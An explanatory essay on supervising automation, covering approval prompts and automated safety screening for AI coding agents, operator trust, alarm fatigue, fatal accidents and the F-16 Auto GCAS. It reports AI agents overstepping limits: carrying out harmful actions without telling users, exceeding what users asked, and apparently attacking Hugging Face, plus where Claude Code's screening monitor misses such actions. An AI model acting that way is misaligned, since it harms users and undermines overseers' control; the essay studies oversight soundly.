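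The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, some of which may have needed help that nobody gave.

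People rarely watch an agent the whole time it works. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to do something else in the meantime, but found the agent's long record tedious to review when they came back. A user who returns after three hours has to work out what the agent did before they can tell whether it went wrong.

#### Many agents

Olsen and Goodrich's fan-out formula, which gives an upper limit on how many robots one person can handle, also applies to software agents. If an agent works for 45 minutes and its user needs 15 minutes to review the result, one person can supervise at most (45 + 15)/15 = 4 agents. If the agent works for three hours and produces four times as much to review, the limit is still four. When agents work longer on their own, one person can supervise more of them only if review time grows more slowly than working time.

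Several agents working together can also fail in ways that are hard to see in any one of them, such as when one agent does not pass on information another needs. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had probably carried out an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

#### The advantage of being able to wait

An agent waiting for permission usually does no harm, so an approver, unlike the driver of a moving car, can take as long as they need to decide. Many decide quickly anyway. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though part of the difference may be the time the repair took.

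### Remedies and their weaknesses

#### Asking only about consequential actions

A tool can limit its approval requests to actions that could do serious damage or are hard to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions, while a log and a later check may be enough for low-risk browsing. In Anthropic's autonomy study, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. Asking for approval of only those would produce about eight prompts per 1,000 actions, few enough for someone to read properly.

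The objection is that someone has to sort the actions correctly in advance. If the rules are too strict, approval fatigue returns, and if they are too loose, dangerous actions go through without a prompt. The same command may be harmless in a test folder and disastrous in a company's main database. A prompt can also come before the wrong step, or too late for anyone to realistically undo the action, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns.

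Another option is to let the agent decide when to ask. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, which suggests that it can partly detect when it is uncertain. But when *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents on tasks where the harm was apparent only from the screen, the agents usually reached the page with the decisive fact and went ahead anyway. Across three configurations, they carried out the harmful action without telling the user in 14.5% to 76.7% of runs, and carried it out and told the user in fewer than 2%.

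#### Making actions reversible

An agent can save an email as a draft, move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, or try a change on a copy first. The user can then judge the result instead of guessing what a command will do. Claude Code's automatic mode edits files inside a project without asking because developers can review the edits in their version history.

Some actions can't be undone, such as posting a password publicly. Undoing an action also requires someone to notice that it was wrong, and reviewers missed most of the hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. A sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach, contains the damage even if nobody notices the mistake. But Anthropic says sandboxes take a lot of upkeep, and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation.

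#### Automatic screening

A second AI model can check an agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic made its version, called "auto mode", the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans in August 2026. Low-risk actions skip the check. A fast filter screens the rest for anything suspicious, and a slower stage reasons about the actions it flags. The screening model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't sway it with a persuasive but wrong justification. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

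In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. A needless block usually only means a retry, so C in the override inequality is small. A less accurate screener could be more disruptive. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five AI supervisors on 87 agent runs, and the supervisors raised false alarms in 18% of their checks on successful runs by Qwen agents.

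The stronger objection is that the screening let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The 89% detection rate in the later experiment came from clearly dangerous commands, which are probably easier to catch.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screening model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows what they meant, so there will still be reasons to ask them even with a better screening model.

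Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions with auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its own experiment gives little reason to think a permission prompt is enough to ensure that they do. A company that follows the advice should give reviewers enough time, show them what an action will change and occasionally plant a dangerous command to see whether they catch it.

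## How errors and false alarms lead operators to ignore or disable a system

Most testers in Anthropic's experiment trusted the agent too much and approved a dangerous command. Operators also sometimes trust a system too little, and ignore a true warning or switch off an aid that would have helped them, often because they have seen the system make errors.

### Trust and self-confidence

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had volunteers run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. The volunteers could leave each controller on or do its work by hand. Lee and Moray introduced faults and asked the volunteers to rate their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

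The volunteers tended to work by hand when their confidence in themselves exceeded their trust in the machine, and to use the automatic controllers when the reverse was true. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) built a statistical model from the ratings of trust and self-confidence and each person's general leaning towards manual or automatic control. The model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how people used the controllers.

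Operators may stop using a machine they consider fairly good because they think they can do the job better themselves. Lee and See describe a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust in it and reliance on it more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can be misplaced. In another experiment they describe, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well.

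#### Why trust recovers slowly

A fault in the pasteurisation plant reduced operators' trust over several trials, and trust took several more to recover after the fault had gone. Trust changed along a roughly exponential curve, fastest at first.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a controller deserves a trust rating of 8 out of 10, and a brief fault cuts an operator's trust to 5.5. If each trial without a fault closes 30% of the gap, the operator's trust after n trials is

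8 − 2.5 × 0.7ⁿ,

which gives about 7.6 after five trials. But this recovery requires the operator to keep using the controller. If their self-confidence is 5, they leave it on, see it work and regain their trust. If their self-confidence is 6, they switch to manual and no longer see what the controller would have done, so their trust may stay at 5.5. A small difference between two operators can thus become a lasting one. Lee and See suggest that this loss of information may be one reason why trust did not fully recover in the experiments.

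A small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large, constant one. People kept using faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Distrust of one controller did not spread to similar controllers that worked independently. Lee also found that operators checked controllers more often when they distrusted them, so some distrust can make an operator a better monitor.

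Operators' first impressions of a machine can persist after its performance changes. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) showed 42 students videos of a simulated self-driving car. In the first ten videos, the car handled every situation for one group and failed every time for the other. Both groups then watched 20 videos containing one, four or six failures.

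Both groups' trust ratings soon matched the car's new accuracy, but their decisions about whether they would take over still depended on the first ten videos. Ten failures in a row is an extreme introduction, and nobody was in a moving car. Still, the result suggests that asking operators whether they trust a repaired system is a poor way to predict whether they will use it.

### Rejecting an aid after seeing it err

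Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, asked students to decide whether slides of terrain each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave its answer. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

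People may ignore or disable a system after an error because they expect machines to be perfect. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) cites a pilot who thought a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch a system off and lose its benefits. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) gives another possible reason, that people doubt whether an algorithm can learn from its mistakes.

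#### Dietvorst's experiments

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people abandon a statistical model even when it predicts better than they do. In three of the five studies, participants used real business students' application data to predict how well the students had done. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. A model made the same predictions from the same data.

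Before the main task, some participants saw the model's predictions alongside the correct answers. Others saw how well a person had predicted, saw both, or saw neither. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or a person's. In most of the studies, the person was the participant themselves.

People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90% to 97% larger in the airline task. In the first study, participants would have earned an average bonus of $1.78 by choosing the model and $1.38 by choosing themselves. Yet in all four studies that made the comparison, people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Among participants who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model outperform the person.

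In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People's confidence in their own predictions averaged 2.70 among those who had seen no predictions and 2.47 among those who had seen their own results, a difference that could have been due to chance.

In the student task, the model's predictions were off by about 23 percentile points on average, so participants who saw this had good reason to expect less of it. But it was a mistake to choose someone whose predictions were even worse.

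The effect may also depend on the size of the model's advantage. On a scale of association from 0 to 1, the published test results correspond to an effect of about 0.38 in the first study, but 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline studies, where the model's error was about half the participants'. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the model's larger advantage may not explain the smaller effects.

#### How general algorithm aversion is

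Jennifer Logg and colleagues found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The participants had generally not watched the algorithm fail, so the finding is compatible with Dietvorst's. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in a field, who may be a better comparison for trained operators.

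Larger reviews also find no general dislike of algorithms. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21, a measure almost identical to Hedges' g). They attribute much of the resistance to context and to how researchers have studied it. *AI aversion or appreciation?*, an analysis of 163 studies, found a small preference for AI (d = 0.27) when people thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for a personal approach. Few operators choose between a human and an AI as these participants did, so the averages are only a rough guide to how people behave in a control room.

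Dietvorst's participants also had to either use the algorithm or reject it entirely, whereas most operators can correct a machine and keep using it. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its predictions even slightly.

People often reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public rejected correct suggestions 45.1% of the time, and people from the US military academy at West Point 44.4%. These figures cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. The study counts every rejection of a correct suggestion in these rounds as algorithm aversion, although some participants may have misread the guide.

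This work gives good evidence that people lose confidence in a machine after they see it make an error, but much weaker evidence that they dislike machines in general.

### False alarms and misses

An operator can lose trust in a warning system in two ways. Joachim Meyer, whose work Lee and See discuss, distinguished compliance, which means acting on a warning, from reliance, which means assuming that all is well when there is no warning. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and missed hazards should mainly reduce reliance.

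A driver whose collision warning sounds at every bridge learns to ignore it and may brake too late for a real obstacle. If the warning instead stays silent as the car approaches a parked van, the driver learns to watch the road rather than wait for the warning. Watching takes effort and leaves less attention for other tasks, but it protects the driver the next time the warning fails to sound.

In practice, the two effects overlap. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested them in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007). They gave 32 students a tracking task and a set of gauges to monitor. Some students had no aid, some had a perfect one, and others had one that was 60% reliable and produced either false alarms or misses. The misses appeared to reduce only reliance, but the false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more.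 This may be because operators notice every false alarm but can overlook a miss.

Designers can reduce false alarms by making a system less sensitive, but it will then usually miss more hazards. Uber made this tradeoff in Tempe when it delayed hard braking to avoid false alarms.

#### Responding to some of the alarms

People who hear many false alarms often respond to some alarms and ignore others. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), James Bliss and colleagues found that most participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so if a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter of them.

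Responding to the same proportion of alarms as are true is a poor strategy unless the operator can tell which ones are true. If a quarter of alarms are true, an operator who ignores them all is right 75% of the time, while one who responds to a random quarter is right only 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Ignoring every alarm is therefore the better strategy if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If a missed hazard is much worse than a needless response, the best strategy may be to respond every time.

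People estimate a system's false-alarm rate from what they hear as well as from their own experience. Lee and See report that false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but that a rumour of a lower false-alarm rate counteracted this. Rewards also matter. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton found that participants in their experiment paid attention only to how often alarms sounded, not to how the automation behaved. They think this was because the reward structure was simple and trusting the automation carried no explicit penalty, which is seldom true outside a laboratory.

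### The 70% estimate

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies to estimate how reliable an aid must be to help at all. People's performance improved with the aid's reliability. The aid began to help at about 70% reliability, and below that people did worse than with no aid.

An aid can make people perform worse because they follow some of its bad advice and spend time and attention on the rest.

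The estimate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the true figure could be from 56% to 84%. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, warns that the estimate averages over very different studies and needs more testing before anyone applies it to finding military targets. Studies of trust also find different thresholds. Lee and See cite evidence that trust starts to fall steeply at 90%, 70% or 60% reliability, depending on the system, and conclude that no single level of reliability leads to disuse.

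The 70% figure is even less useful for rare hazards, because reliability in these experiments usually meant the share of cases the aid got right. When hazards are rare, a system can get almost every case right even if nearly all its warnings are false.

### Why most warnings of rare hazards are false

Suppose a warning system checks for a hazard at regular intervals, and one interval in 10,000 contains one. The system detects 99% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe intervals. In a million intervals:

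- 100 contain a hazard, and the system warns of 99 of them.
- 999,900 are safe, and the system gives a false alarm in 9,999 of them.

The operator therefore hears 10,098 warnings, of which 99 are true, or about 1 in 100. In general, the share of warnings that are true is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·a),

where p is the chance of a hazard, d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate.

If each interval lasts ten seconds, a hazard occurs about once every 28 hours. The operator hears a false alarm about every 17 minutes, or about 100 between hazards.

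Better detection would barely raise the share of warnings that are true. Even if the system caught every hazard, 100 of 10,099 warnings would be true, which is still about 1 in 100. Only a lower false-alarm rate would raise that share substantially.

| False-alarm rate in safe intervals | False alarms per million intervals | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
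| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

The table holds the detection rate at 99%, but with the same sensor, a stricter threshold would usually make the system detect fewer hazards.

This system is correct in 99% of intervals, far above the 70% threshold. An alarm that never sounded would be correct in 99.99% of them, but it would miss every hazard. The experiments behind the 70% estimate presented hazards much more often than once in 10,000 intervals, because otherwise most sessions would have contained none.

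When the system gives no warning, however, a hazard is very unlikely, since only one of the 989,902 intervals without a warning contains one. An operator can therefore reasonably rely on this system while having little faith in any single warning. But an operator who matched their response rate to the share of warnings that are true, as most of Bliss's participants did, would respond to about 1% of warnings and catch about one hazard in 100.

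### Two accidents

Some alarms are correct but useless, because they alert operators to something harmless or already known. These nuisance alarms have much the same effect as false ones, and they were part of the background to two fatal accidents.

#### Korean Air 801

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 approached Guam at night in rain. The radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway at the correct angle was out of service, and the crew descended too early. The Boeing 747 hit a hill about three miles short of the runway, killing 228 of the 254 people on board.

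Guam's air traffic control had a system that warned controllers when an aircraft was dangerously low. The FAA had turned it off within a radius of 54 nautical miles because it produced too many nuisance alerts. Its full range was 55 nautical miles, so it still worked only in a ring one mile wide, less than 4% of the original area. The FAA noted in a 1995 evaluation that the warnings were off, but nobody restored them.

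The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) found that a working warning system would have alerted the controller about a minute before impact, leaving enough time to warn the crew. The board identified the probable cause as the captain's poor handling of the approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor it, and listed the FAA's decision to inhibit the warnings as a contributing factor.

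The controller received no warning because other people had removed warnings for an area that included the runway approach, where an aircraft flying too low is most likely to hit the ground.

#### The Washington Metro collision

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train hit a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. Metro detected its trains with track circuits, which send an electrical signal through a section of rail. A train's wheels short-circuit the signal, and the control system then registers the section as occupied. One circuit failed to detect the stationary train, so the automatic control system treated the track as clear and commanded the train behind to travel at up to 55 mph.

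The faulty circuit had been failing to detect trains since a maintenance crew replaced part of it five days earlier. A computer in Metro's control centre raised an alarm when a circuit behaved strangely, but it raised some 8,000 of these alarms a week, or one about every 75 seconds, according to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains Near Fort Totten Station* (2010). Most cleared by themselves, and staff had come to treat them as routine.

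The alarms were only part of the problem. The NTSB blamed the accident on failed track circuit equipment and on Metro's failure to regularly use a test its engineers had developed after a near-collision in 2005. That test could have found the fault without anyone having to pick out the right alarm.

### How often people ignore alarms

#### Hospitals

"Alarm fatigue" is the hospital term for the effect of too many alarms on staff. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms, and the audible ones averaged 187 per bed per day. They checked 12,671 alarms that signalled an abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false.

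Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 551 hours of nursing care for *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017). Monitors raised 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 required action. The nurses' median response time was 10.4 minutes.

The nurses could hardly have answered every alarm. At two minutes each, answering them all would have taken about 390 hours, or 43 minutes per patient for every hour of care. A nurse with three patients would have needed more than two hours to answer each hour's alarms. This overstates the load, because one visit can deal with several alarms, but answering everything would still have left little time for care.

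Doctors also override many of the warnings that appear when they order drugs. In *Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alert Overrides in Inpatients* (2018), Karen Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode 73% of the warnings studied, which covered allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of these overrides appropriate, so doctors wrongly overrode roughly three in ten of all the warnings.

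#### Cars

Drivers can switch a feature off. For *Crash Avoidance and Driver Assistance Technologies – Are They Used?* (2018), Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked about 1,000 cars that owners had brought to dealers for service. Systems that warn of a collision ahead or brake to avoid it were on in 93% of the cars that had them, but lane departure warning and lane-keeping systems were on in only 51%.

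One likely reason is how often each system intervenes when the driver sees no danger. A lane warning can sound whenever a driver changes lanes without signalling or cuts a bend on an empty road, while collision warnings are usually much rarer. Drivers do accept some designs of lane system, however. When the institute later repeated its checks on newer cars, 87% had their lane systems on.

These figures show only whether drivers left a feature on, and a driver can leave a warning on but stop noticing or responding to it.

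### When ignoring or disabling a system is right

Ignoring a system is disuse only if using it would have improved the outcome. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment where it is easy to calculate whether it would have. Participants searched simulated buildings as fast as they could, and a robot advised them whether to wear heavy armour. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added a 20-second penalty.

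A search in light armour takes 3 + 20q seconds on average, where q is the chance of gunmen. Heavy armour is faster only if q is above 20%, so participants would do better to ignore the robot's warnings if only one in ten were true.

For a warning system in general, responding is worthwhile if

q·m·L > (1 − q)·C.

Here q is the share of warnings that are true, and m is the chance that the operator would miss the hazard without the warning. As in the override inequality, L is the harm of an uncaught hazard and C is the harm of a needless response.

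In the earlier example, only about 1% of warnings are true. If the operator would miss every hazard without them, responding is worthwhile when the hazard would do more than about 100 times as much harm as a needless response. If the operator would notice 90% of the hazards anyway, that threshold rises to about 1,000 times. A quick look at a screen does so little harm that it would often be worthwhile in either case, but emergency braking on a busy motorway might not be. Operators may therefore be right to check every warning and act on only some of them.

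In one study of air traffic control, a high rate of false alarms seems to have done little harm. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens and colleagues analysed nearly 500 alerts about aircraft on converging paths at five American centres. About 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored more of the true ones or responded to them more slowly. Controllers often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded. They had a radar picture to judge from, much as Petrov could compare the satellite warning with briefings and ground radar.

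#### Signs of justified and unjustified distrust

An investigator can check whether operators respond differently to true and false warnings. In Bonafide's study, nurses took about 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for life-threatening heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes to respond to other alarms, which suggests they were sorting alarms by importance. But their response time also rose by about 15% with each hour of the shift. A nurse's tiredness does not make an alarm less likely to be true, so that part of the delay was not justified distrust.

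Operators also can't easily judge a warning system from experience alone, because they notice every false alarm but may never encounter the hazard. Suppose an operator has heard 50 warnings, all of them false. The chance of this is 61% if one warning in 100 is true, and 95% if one in 1,000 is true. The operator can't tell these two systems apart, although the first gives ten times as many true warnings for the same number of alarms. Collecting records from many operators can reveal the difference.

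#### Switching a system off

An operator needs a better reason to disable a system than to ignore one of its warnings, because disabling it also blocks later warnings that would have been correct. Whether disabling is justified depends on how much of the system the operator switches off, how long it stays off, and what protection remains.

The Lufthansa crew who switched off part of their A321's air-data system in 2014 had good reasons. The fault persisted, and they could see that the aircraft was not about to stall. They gave up automatic stall protection only for the rest of that flight, and both pilots knew it was off and monitored the aircraft themselves.

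At Guam, a nuisance alert required a moment of a controller's attention and perhaps a radio call, while a missed warning could lead to hundreds of deaths. The FAA left almost the whole area without warnings for at least two years, and the crews flying into Guam had no reason to know this. The agency could instead have excluded only the places that caused the most nuisance alerts, or adjusted the altitudes at which the system gave a warning.

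## Building systems that operators keep switched on

At Guam, the FAA switched off most of a warning system because of nuisance alerts. F-16 fighter pilots can also switch off the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It protects only the pilots who leave it on, and many disliked the idea. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of ASASI slides on aviation safety, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots. According to the slides, engineers had begun work on the system by 1983. The US Air Force began using it in late 2014.

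In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Weber (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to pilots flying working aircraft into the ground. These pilots may have lost track of which way is up, concentrated too hard on a target or fainted in a tight turn. Earlier systems only sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot can't respond to.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. At the instructor's third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that rate, the aircraft would have fallen 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds.

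### How Auto GCAS works

Auto GCAS is a form of run-time assurance in which the primary controller is a person. While the aircraft flies, the system repeats these steps:

1. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now.
2. It compares that path with a stored digital map of the terrain, adding a safety margin.
3. While the path clears the terrain, it leaves the pilot alone. Two arrowheads, called chevrons, move towards each other on the pilot's head-up display as the limit approaches.
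4. When the path touches the margin, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.
5. Once the aircraft is going to clear the ground, it returns control to the pilot, who can also interrupt the manoeuvre at any point.

The system tests the recovery path, not the current one, so a pilot can dive steeply at a target without setting it off. It always recovers with the same manoeuvre, which made verification easier for engineers, and pilots had already learned to recover that way.

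Air Combat Command reports that flight tests up to 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries with no failures. If those tests were typical of real emergencies, engineers could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of recoveries would fail. But test crews plan their dives and fly well-maintained aircraft, so the tests provide little evidence about what happens when equipment breaks.

### Why avoiding collisions came third

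The designers ranked their requirements. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list them in this order:

1. Do no harm. The recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable. It must not begin during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or after a fault in equipment the system depends on.
2. Do not impede. The system must not interrupt landings or interfere with the mission. Pilots can switch it off, or choose a setting with smaller margins for flying close to the ground.
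3. Avoid collision.

When two requirements conflict, the higher-ranked one takes precedence. After a sensor fault, for example, Auto GCAS stays idle even if the aircraft is heading for a mountain. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. Pilots hardly ever need the recovery, but a pull-up at the wrong moment could ruin an attack or cause an accident on an otherwise normal flight.

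#### When a recovery becomes a nuisance

To apply the second requirement, engineers had to define a nuisance. They counted a recovery as nuisance-free if it began after an alert pilot would have pulled up. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated the timing and their anxiety.

The researchers measured time available, meaning the seconds left until even the hardest pull-up would only just clear the ground. They counted a recovery as a nuisance only if it started with at least 1.5 seconds left. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 310 metres in that time. Earlier designers had used height above the ground, but a height that feels safe in a shallow descent can be fatal in a steep dive.

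#### The price of acting later

A later recovery interrupts fewer alert pilots but leaves less room for errors in the map, the navigation or the predicted path. Suppose, hypothetically, that alert pilots pull up with 3 seconds available on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 seconds, and that the system's estimate of the time available has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. If the two vary independently and each follows a bell curve, the trade-off looks like this:

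| Time available when the system acts | Needless recoveries per 10,000 dives by alert pilots | Recoveries too late per 10,000 dives by unconscious pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 52 | 228 |
| 1.5 s | 274 | 13 |
| 2.0 s | 1,002 | 0.3 |

Acting at 2.0 seconds instead of 1.5 would save about 13 more unconscious pilots in every 10,000, but it would more than triple the number of alert pilots interrupted. If the extra interruptions led pilots to switch the system off on more than about one flight in 750, the earlier setting would save fewer lives overall. This supports ranking collision avoidance third, because once a system recovers nearly every aircraft it is allowed to, designers can save more pilots by giving them less reason to switch it off than by making it act earlier.

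### What pilots thought of it

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots' trust depended most on the system's record of avoiding false alarms. They also mentioned its reliability, the familiar manoeuvre, and the chevrons that let them anticipate a recovery. But test pilots know far more about a new system than the squadrons that later receive it. Niedober et al. (2014) studied the engineers and attributed part of the system's success to the close fit between the engineers' culture and the test pilots'.

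A field study from 2015 to 2018 followed opinion among operational F-16 pilots. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises the three years:

| Year | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

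The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery. In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, early errors had made them uncertain, and some units flew with it off. By the third year, the system was part of their training. Pilots could also start the recovery themselves with a switch, and doing so in training made the manoeuvre familiar.

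Lyons calls the cockpit video of the Arizona student's recovery the tipping point. One video is weak statistical evidence because it can't show how often the system pulls up for no reason. But it did show the system recovering the aircraft when the pilot couldn't, which might be what a sceptical pilot cares about most.

The study can't separate the effect of the video from the effects of training, experience or software improvements, because they all came in the same three years. The samples also shrank by more than a third, and the summary gives no trust scores. Still, pilots trusted the system more as they gained evidence about it, which is the right reason to trust it more.

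*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) reports the first-year results more favourably. It found that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately, with healthy scepticism. The two accounts are compatible, because moderate trust may have been appropriate for a new system with faults. Pilots often blamed those faults on particular hardware, which let them distrust a component without rejecting the whole idea.

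#### The risk of too much trust

Pilots who believe Auto GCAS will always save them may fly more aggressively or use it as a combat tool. Lyons and colleagues warn that the chevrons could encourage this by showing pilots how much closer to the ground they can go. The designers assumed pilots would fly as they had before. If pilots take more risks, some of the safety benefit disappears, and a fault in the system becomes more dangerous.

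### Saves and losses

The official count is 13 lives and 12 aircraft saved, according to Castrejon's Air Force Research Laboratory article, *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*. The manufacturer gives the same totals in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

Any such count depends on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot fainted in an F-16 without Auto GCAS and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. He woke after repeated calls from another pilot and flew home. If Auto GCAS had pulled him up first, the Air Force might reasonably have counted a life saved. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. Lyons and colleagues write that designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds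 of accident in the historical record, so about one in 50 would still happen even if the system met that goal.

Auto GCAS also can't help an aircraft that has lost the equipment the system needs. In 2023, an American F-16 crashed in a field in South Korea after partially losing power (Cohen, 2024, *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*). The trouble began 11 seconds after take-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that essential systems, including the navigation unit and Auto GCAS itself, began to fail within the next 30 seconds. Investigators never found the cause of the electrical failure.

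A crash in Taiwan shows how easily people can overestimate Auto GCAS. Chin (2026) reports in *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems* that Captain Hsin Po-yi disappeared over the sea on 6 January 2026 in an F-16V, one of 139 Taiwanese jets without the system. He had reported a software problem and seemed disoriented. Auto GCAS is meant to protect disoriented pilots, and the crash led to demands to install it faster. But a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS takes data from the mission computer and could not have worked if that computer had failed. The air force has said a computer failure might have caused the crash.

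Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up the work, and the Americans released new flight-control software for testing in July, according to *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that the whole fleet should have the upgrade by the end of 2028.

### Other ways to match trust to performance

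The designers of Auto GCAS could keep false alarms rare because flying into the ground is a well-defined hazard and they had good maps. When a machine will keep making mistakes, its operator needs help to tell which outputs to trust. A useful test of that help is correct reliance, which means that operators follow the machine more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Ratings of trust can't measure this, because they can rise or fall without operators getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

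#### Warnings that state how likely the hazard is

An ordinary alarm reduces a sensor's evidence to a yes or a no, while a likelihood alarm indicates roughly how likely a hazard is, for example with one signal for a possible hazard and another for a probable one.

In the earlier example of a rare hazard, the operator heard 10,098 warnings, of which only 99 were true. Suppose the same system could put 60 of the true warnings and 60 of the false ones in a "probable" category, and the rest in a "possible" category. Half of the "probable" warnings would be true, so an operator could stop other work to respond to them. Only about one in 256 of the 9,978 "possible" warnings would be true. Operators may stop looking at these altogether and miss the 39 real hazards among them.

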